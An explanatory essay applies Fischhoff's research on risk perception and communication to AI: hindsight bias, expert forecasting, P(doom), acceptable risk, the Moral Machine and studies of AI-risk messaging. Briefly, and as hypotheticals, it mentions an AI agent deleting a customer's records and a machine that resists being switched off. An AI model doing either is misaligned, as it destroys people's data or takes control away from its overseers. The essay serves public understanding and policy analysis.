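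Hindsight bias can mislead anyone who investigates an AI accident. Suppose a company's AI agent deletes a customer's records, and investigators find a worrying message in its logs from a week earlier. The message will look like an obvious warning, but staff may have seen hundreds like it that led to nothing. Reviewers should look at those other messages before they blame anyone. They could also use an exercise that Slovic and Fischhoff tested in 1977, which greatly reduced the bias by having people write a short explanation of how an event that did not happen could have happened. The best protection is a dated record, written before the accident, of what people expected, because it doesn't depend on anyone's memory.

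### Consulting experts about a technology

Most important decisions about technology concern events with no useful track record, so governments turn to expert elicitation, a structured procedure for obtaining probabilities from specialists. IFP's *Can Policymakers Trust Forecasters?* (2023) quotes Granger Morgan and Max Henrion, who wrote in 1990 that such judgments may be badly flawed but "are often the only game in town". Morgan, a colleague of Fischhoff's at Carnegie Mellon, also points out in *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making* (2014) that on some topics no one has the knowledge to make an informed prediction.

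Experts' past forecasts of the cost and performance of technologies have often been poor, and the true value has fallen outside their ranges too often. An engineer who knows a technology well may know little about the regulations, prices and public attitudes that will affect it. To improve such forecasts, Savage, Davis, Fischhoff and Morgan proposed a hybrid procedure in 2021. Technical specialists judge the technology, people who understand adoption and public policy add their judgments, and the process repeats so that each group can respond to the other.

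In the pilot study, forecasters who were briefed on policy, economic and social factors gave wider ranges than forecasters who received no help. This is encouraging because experts' ranges are often too narrow, but wider ranges are an improvement only if they contain the true value more often. The pilot also tested briefings, which are simpler than the full procedure of repeated exchanges between two groups of experts. It remained unclear whether the full procedure produces more accurate forecasts.

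Energy researchers have begun to compare forecasts with results. In *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) checked forecasts of energy costs against the values observed in 2019. Statistical models came closer than experts, and their ranges included the true value more often. Both models and experts underestimated progress for almost every technology. Jessika Trancik of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published a comment in the same journal that summer, *Testing and improving technology forecasts for better climate policy*.

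If the hybrid method were applied to AI, machine-learning researchers would discuss their forecasts with people who know about electricity supply, regulation and how firms adopt software. This seems most useful for questions about AI's effects, because a researcher who correctly predicts when a system will be able to do an accountant's job may still be badly wrong about when accountants will lose their jobs.

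### Keeping score

Intelligence agencies have the same problem as technology forecasters, with the added difficulty that much of their work is secret. *Intelligence Analysis for Tomorrow*, a 2011 report by the National Research Council committee that Fischhoff chaired, called for agencies to score their forecasts against what happened. Without those scores, an agency can't tell which of its methods work, and its analysts miss the feedback that weather forecasters get every day.

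From 2011 to 2015 IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, ran a large forecasting tournament. According to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, five teams and a control group gave probabilities for hundreds of questions, mostly about world events between a month and a year away. The Good Judgment Project, run by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, won. *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition*, a study of the tournament, found that forecasters' confidence roughly matched their accuracy. It cites a volume that Fischhoff and Cherie Chauvin edited as a companion to the committee's report, but the citation doesn't show that the committee's work led to the tournament.

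The result shows that people can avoid overconfidence when they make many forecasts and soon find out how they did. It is weaker evidence about forecasts of rare disasters, because the organisers chose questions for which a reasonable answer lay between 10% and 90%. Forecasters who do well in that range may not be able to tell a 1% risk from a 0.01% risk.

### P(doom) and the date of powerful AI

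P(doom) is a person's stated probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Fischhoff does not appear to have offered one. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) collects some recent figures. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who helped to develop neural networks, called 10% "not unreasonable" but added that nobody really knows how to make a sensible estimate. The Automatic AI Risks Outlook, a project in which AI systems do the forecasting, put the chance that AI kills about a tenth of the world's population below 0.5% by 2030 and below 5% by 2050.

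The gap between these numbers is larger than it first seems. Hubinger's probability should be the smaller one, because it is for killing everyone rather than a tenth of humanity, and by a date earlier than 2050, yet it is at least twice as large.

Experience won't soon show which forecasts of extinction are right. If one forecaster gives extinction within ten years a 10% chance, another gives it 0.5%, and humanity survives, the odds that the first forecaster was right rather than the second should fall by only about a tenth, because survival was 90% likely according to the first and 99.5% likely according to the second. If humanity doesn't survive, no one will be left to score the forecasts. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, accept that ordinary forecasting tournaments suit such questions badly, because feedback is slow and short-term events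 that stand in for the long-term outcome are hard to find. The AI forecasting project partly addresses this by also predicting smaller disasters, such as a thousand deaths. Those forecasts can be checked, although a good record on small accidents wouldn't prove that someone can forecast extinction.

Dates for AI milestones are easier to test. The Forecasting Research Institute reported in June 2026 on when experts expect AI to beat 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster, someone with an unusually accurate record, said 2047. Their agreement doesn't guarantee accuracy, because both groups may rely on the same assumptions. The energy forecasts suggest that experts may underestimate the speed of progress, but AI forecasts have a history of overestimating it. In 1965 Herbert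 Simon, one of the field's founders, predicted that machines would be able to do any human work within twenty years.

Harford questions the purpose of P(doom) more than its accuracy. People make predictions to start conversations, attract attention or build a reputation, as well as to improve decisions. Even a correct forecast can overlook the question that matters. He describes planners at a mainframe manufacturer who carefully forecast the demand for computing power but gave no serious thought to whether people would get it from mainframes or laptops. Likewise, two people can both say 10% while one fears an engineered pandemic and the other a machine that resists being switched off, and those risks would need different policies.

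Fischhoff discussed probabilities of this kind in *Thinking about the indeterminate*, his 2005 review of *Catastrophe*, a book by the American judge Richard Posner. The review, published in *Issues in Science and Technology*, covers asteroid strikes, abrupt climate change, bioterrorism and physics experiments, but does not mention AI. Fischhoff agreed that for such events even a rational and well-informed person would "hardly know what gambles we are taking with our world". He thought this left a gap in Posner's argument, because if we don't know how large the risks are, we can't know that we are doing too little about some of them and too much about others.

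Fischhoff was also careful about using the past as a guide. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, many Americans drove instead of flying, although driving was much riskier according to past statistics. He thought that reasonable people could believe those statistics no longer applied to flying. Disputes about AI often depend on the same issue, because the record of earlier technologies can reassure only people who think AI is similar to them rather than fundamentally different.

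Even if people refuse to give a P(doom), a government still has to decide what to do, and its decision will imply something about the probability. Suppose a safety measure would certainly prevent a catastrophe 1,000 times as costly as the measure itself. On a simple comparison of expected costs, the measure is worth adopting if the catastrophe has more than a 0.1% chance of happening. An official who rejects it without giving a probability is acting as if the chance were lower than that, unless she doubts that the measure would work or disputes the costs.

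Words are a poor substitute for numbers in a forecast. In slides on the National Academies website, Morgan describes what happened when senior members of a scientific advisory board to the US Environmental Protection Agency put numbers on words that the agency might use for cancer risks. The lowest probability that members would call "likely" varied by a factor of about 10,000, and some members' range for "likely" overlapped with others' range for "not likely".

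The example also shows when a precise P(doom) is unnecessary. Someone who says 10% and someone who says 0.5% should both support the measure, because both estimates are above the threshold. If the catastrophe were only 20 times as costly as the measure, the threshold would be 5% and they would disagree. They would then need to debate P(doom), with a definition of the catastrophe, a deadline and the reasons on each side.

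## How to inform the public and policymakers about AI risk

A forecast helps people only if they can understand it and see how it affects their choices. Fischhoff has worked on that problem for decades, but he has said very little about AI to the public or to officials. His publication list up to July 2024 has nothing on chatbots or AI catastrophe. His public remarks on AI are mainly the 2019 letter about the Moral Machine and a passage on self-driving cars in his Scientific American article from the same year, *When Assessing Novel Risks, Facts Are Not Enough*.

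Analysts estimate a complicated risk by breaking it into parts. For a self-driving car, these might include whether the sensors detect a pedestrian, whether the pedestrian behaves predictably, and whether the driver takes over in time. Fischhoff thought the science was weak on most of this. Physicists understood the laser sensors but not how they perform in snow and gloom, and hardly anyone had studied how pedestrians behave around such cars. Research on drivers suggested that they could not stay alert enough for rare emergencies. Experts therefore had to rely on judgment, and he warned that feedback would be "a long time coming". Driverless taxis have since carried passengers for years, providing some of that feedback.

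Fischhoff's advice on communication comes from work on other hazards, such as radon, vaccines and climate change. Applying it to chatbots or advanced AI is an inference from that work.

### Why numbers, comparisons and reassurance fail

*Risk Perception and Communication Unplugged* (Fischhoff, 1995) describes seven strategies that organisations tend to try in turn, each time believing that the latest one is all they need. They begin by getting the numbers right and saying nothing. This often works, because many risks never attract attention, but when one does, people wonder why nobody mentioned it. Organisations then release their numbers, often much as the analysts produced them, and find that outsiders can make little sense of them. An AI company that publishes a long technical report on a new model may find the same.

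The third strategy is to explain the numbers, focusing on those that could change people's decisions. Jon Merz, one of Fischhoff's doctoral students, calculated which possible side effects of an operation on the carotid artery would change a rational patient's decision, and found that only a few would. Fischhoff concluded that doctors should hide nothing, but that their main duty was to make sure patients understood those few.

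Replacing the numbers with words such as "likely" doesn't solve the problem, because people interpret those words so differently. Comparisons with familiar risks do more harm. An AI company might say that its chatbot is less dangerous than driving. Even if that is true, it gives nobody a reason to accept the chatbot, because people accept the risk of driving to get somewhere. A guide to risk comparisons for managers of chemical plants warned them in capital letters that using its data this way could severely damage their credibility.

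Describing the benefits is an improvement, since people need to know both the risks and the benefits. But wording can still sway them. A payment seems worse when it is called a "sure loss" than when it is called an "insurance premium", and a doubled risk may sound alarming even if it has only risen from one in a million to two in a million. Courtesy also helps, because people who feel disrespected suspect that others will ignore their interests. But if the case is weak, a polished delivery can make the audience more suspicious.

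Fischhoff's final strategy is partnership, because the earlier strategies give the public no part in finding solutions. Laypeople often know things that experts don't, such as how people really use a product or whether an evacuation plan would work. The earlier experts ask them, the more their answers can affect the analysis. Teachers, for example, could tell an AI company how pupils get around its age checks before the company decides what to test. Partners still need accurate numbers and clear explanations, and they will still disagree about some things, though Fischhoff hoped for "fewer, but better conflicts".

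His history is a personal account that he called "quite speculative", and cases in which early communication prevented a dispute are hard to study. The essay is therefore better evidence of how communicators go wrong than of how well partnership works.

### A worked example: a parent and a companion chatbot

A mental model is a person's picture of how something works. In the mental models approach, communicators design a message by comparing what experts know with what the audience believes and needs for its decision. *The Science of Risk Communication* (Fischhoff, 2021), a set of slides for a meeting on low-dose radiation, lists applications of the approach including breast cancer, tornadoes, smart meters and phishing, but not AI.

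Suppose a charity wants to help parents decide whether to let a 13-year-old use a companion chatbot, software that plays the part of a friend or partner.

1. **Map the expert knowledge.** Child psychologists and engineers draw an influence diagram, in which an arrow from one factor to another means that the first affects the second. Arrows might run from loneliness to hours of use, from hours of use to sleep, and from the chatbot's replies about self-harm to whether the child tells an adult. The charity keeps the factors that could change a parent's choice between allowing the chatbot, limiting it and refusing it.
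2. **Interview parents.** The interviewer starts with open questions, so as not to put ideas into their heads. Some parents may believe that a person reads every conversation about self-harm. Others may mention something the experts missed, such as children using the chatbot on a friend's phone.
3. **Survey more parents.** Interviews reveal which beliefs exist but not how common they are. If 60% of parents wrongly believe that a person monitors the conversations and 3% believe that the chatbot is a person, the first mistake deserves more space.
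4. **Draft the message.** It should fill the important gaps, correct the common mistakes and confirm what parents already have right.
5. **Test it and revise.** Parents think aloud as they read, while the charity listens for anything that confuses or offends them or that they notice is missing. It also listens for misunderstandings that the parents themselves don't notice.

Even a simple message needs testing. Some people misread "a 70 percent chance of rain" as meaning it will rain for 70% of the time or over 70% of the area. They understand the number, but not what it refers to. In the same way, a parent could misread "not suitable for all children" as a warning about swearing.

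The approach depends on a reliable expert diagram. Companion chatbots change quickly, so the charity would have to keep checking its facts. For AI catastrophe, experts disagree about which arrows belong in the diagram and how strong they are. An honest message would have to explain that disagreement without suggesting that all guesses are equally good, a mistake Fischhoff thought people made about climate science.

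### Informing and persuading

Fischhoff wants organisations to keep informing people separate from persuading them. A vaccination campaign succeeds if more people get vaccinated, but an informative message about vaccines succeeds if people understand their choice, even if some then decide against vaccination. The National Academies committee on allocating COVID-19 vaccines, on which Fischhoff served, kept the two jobs apart by giving them separate chapters and missions.

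Fischhoff considers a message adequate if it contains the facts that matter for good decisions and people can access, understand and trust those facts. These criteria don't depend on what people decide, so the charity's leaflet could succeed with two parents who make opposite choices, perhaps because one has a child with no other friends. Trust is the hardest criterion to interpret, because people may trust a message more than it deserves. A company could describe its own chatbot clearly but leave out the most worrying fact, so somebody outside the company should help decide which facts matter.

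Fischhoff applied this view even to a danger he considered urgent. His 2007 article on climate change has "Non-persuasive communication" in its title. Three years later, he co-signed a letter to *Science* headed "Time to take action on climate change", so he evidently doesn't think experts must withhold their opinions. His reasons for informing people include respect for their right to disagree. People who accept the same facts can still want different things. For example, someone may like carbon dioxide capture in general but oppose it at coal plants because it could make destructive mining more acceptable.

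### Acceptable risk depends on the alternatives

Policymakers often ask how much risk from AI is acceptable. *Acceptable Risk* (1981), by Fischhoff, Lichtenstein, Slovic, Stephen Derby and Ralph Keeney, argues that asking how much risk is acceptable is the wrong question.

1. People choose between options, and doing nothing is usually one of them.
2. Each option has benefits and costs as well as risks.
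3. An option with a large risk can therefore be the best one if its benefits are large, and an option with a small risk can be a bad choice if it does no good.
4. Which option is best also depends on what else is available and on how much the person choosing cares about each consequence.

Acceptable risk is therefore the risk that comes with the option people choose after weighing all its consequences against those of the alternatives, and no level of risk is acceptable in itself.

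A hypothetical AI company is deciding what to do with a new model that is good at finding security flaws. The figures below are invented and share one unit, such as millions of dollars.

| Option | Benefit | Expected harm | Benefit minus harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release now | 100 | 40 | 60 |
| Delay six months for testing | 85 | 15 | 70 |
| Restrict to approved users | 50 | 5 | 45 |

Delay is the best option, so the acceptable risk is 15, although restricting the model would be safer. If engineers invented a filter that let the company release the model immediately with a benefit of 95 and an expected harm of 10, that option would score 85. A risk of 15 would then no longer be acceptable, even though the delayed model would be as dangerous as before. The acceptable risk also depends on people's values. In the original table, someone who gives harm more than 3.5 times as much weight as benefit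 should prefer restriction.

The totals don't show who gains and who loses. The company might get most of the benefit while hospitals and small firms suffer the attacks. Fischhoff wanted projects to offer each person exposed to the risk an acceptable trade, with compensation if necessary. He also praises the US Food and Drug Administration's framework for judging drugs because it makes ethical trade-offs explicit instead of hiding them in one number, as the last column of this table does.

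A rule that forbids release above a fixed level of danger is still easier to enforce than a new weighing of costs and benefits for every model, especially when the company supplies the estimates. Fischhoff's argument doesn't rule out such limits, but it implies that whoever sets one should say what benefits and alternatives they considered, and revise the limit when those change.

### The Moral Machine and unsettled values

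Weighing options requires values, and a survey seems like an easy way to learn the public's values. Edmond Awad, Iyad Rahwan and others created the Moral Machine survey to do this for self-driving cars. People chose whether a car facing an unavoidable accident should stay on course or swerve, and according to Scimex they made almost 40 million such decisions.

Dewitt, Fischhoff and Sahlin (2019), in *'Moral machine' experiment is no basis for policymaking*, rejected using the experiment's results to make policy. Fischhoff's earlier research gives a good reason to agree with them. He had argued since about 1980 that people may not have settled values on unfamiliar questions, so they work out an answer on the spot, and the wording can influence it. In one of his studies, people chose between a vaccine that gave complete protection against one of two strains of a disease and one that gave 50%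 protection against both. Most chose the first, although the overall chance of illness was the same. Collecting millions of answers gives a precise average for one version of a question, but it can't show whether people would answer another version the same way.

The survey's creators said that they did not endorse valuing some people above others or suggest that cars should do so. They wanted to learn which rules the public would find acceptable, because they thought people might otherwise not embrace self-driving cars. That is a reasonable aim, and a regulator would want to know if a rule was likely to cause outrage, but answers that depend on wording are a poor guide to outrage too. The survey also made people choose whom to spare and gave them no way to say that every life should count equally. Fleischfresser's *How morally egalitarian are we?* describes later research suggesting that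 people may be more egalitarian than the results implied.

Regulators can give people time to form a view before asking for it. Fischhoff cites a Food and Drug Administration programme in which patients describe their illness and treatment in their own terms and regulators then judge what is relevant. An AI regulator could ask a group of citizens to hear from experts, discuss a rule and then say what they want. This would involve far fewer people than an online survey, and the choice of experts could influence their answers, but they would have thought about the rule before answering.

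### Should warnings about AI move people to act?

Some campaigners think informing people is not enough. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that voters rank AI low among their concerns, which leaves policy to companies and lobbyists. They want messages that mobilise the public, and think warnings of extinction do this badly because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and can't relate the danger to their own lives. They concede that they have no direct evidence that these mechanisms apply to AI.

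In October 2025 they tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans, three on each of six themes: children, jobs, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each person saw 15 random sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling in each set. Messages about jobs scored highest on average, those about children also did well, and those about existential risk came last, although extinction is the most dreadful outcome on the list. Existential risk ranked worst or second worst in most demographic groups and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

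This method ranks messages against each other, so it doesn't measure whether any of them would get people to sign a petition or call a politician. Three messages are also a small sample of what someone could say about extinction. In the mental health theme, for example, one unpopular message about an AI therapist dragged down the average. Jobs may also be a less promising theme than their score suggests. People in focus groups cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the threat to politics, and often thought retraining was their own responsibility.

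The conflict with Fischhoff is clearest over stories of teenagers who killed themselves after talking to chatbots. Trippenbach and colleagues note that vivid stories make people think such deaths are more common than they may be, and they recommend stories of present-day harm "regardless of how common they may be". A message that relies on this mistake fails Fischhoff's tests, because it leaves people with a false belief about a fact that matters to their decision. In a five-country survey the paper draws on, 52% of parents worried about their child forming a friendship with an AI and 69% about a romance. Those parents need to know how likely serious harm is and what reduces it, which they would not learn from a frightening story alone.

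The campaigners are right that clear information about AI policy is of little use to people who never look for it, and that a public that pays no attention has little influence. Fischhoff's method doesn't solve this problem, though he himself wrote that partnerships should "generate concern where it is warranted". A campaign could meet his standard by using true stories, saying how common the harm is and being open about its aims. Openness matters because Trippenbach and colleagues hope that anger about everyday harms will also lead to safeguards against catastrophe, such as independent audits and testing before release. They admit that it might lead only to age limits for chatbots.

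Others object to extinction warnings because they might distract people from harm that AI is already doing. *Big bang, low bar* (2024) quotes a *Nature* editorial that called for an end to talk of "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI poses risks today. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Hoes and Gilardi tested this through three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read five headlines about AI's existential risks, immediate risks or benefits, while a control group read none. All of them then judged what AI could do, how likely various outcomes were and how much each would matter.

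The existential headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. In the second experiment, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, as the distraction theory predicts, but the result narrowly missed statistical significance after a correction for the number of tests. The larger third experiment found a change of 0.11 in the opposite direction, small enough to be due to chance. In that experiment, people in every group thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

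This is fairly good evidence that a few headlines don't make people stop caring about bias or job losses. It is weaker evidence about politics, because a person can rate both dangers highly, but a parliament that spends a month on one has less time for the other. The experiments also measured reactions to a single set of headlines, not to years of news coverage.

The two studies are compatible, because extinction warnings can change what people believe about AI and still be worse than other messages at making them want to act. For someone who wants to inform the public, the Hoes and Gilardi result is more useful, because it removes one reason for not mentioning extinction. But neither study tested whether people understood what they had read. Researchers could test this by asking readers to explain in their own words how AI might cause a catastrophe, how much experts disagree about it and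 what a proposed law would do.
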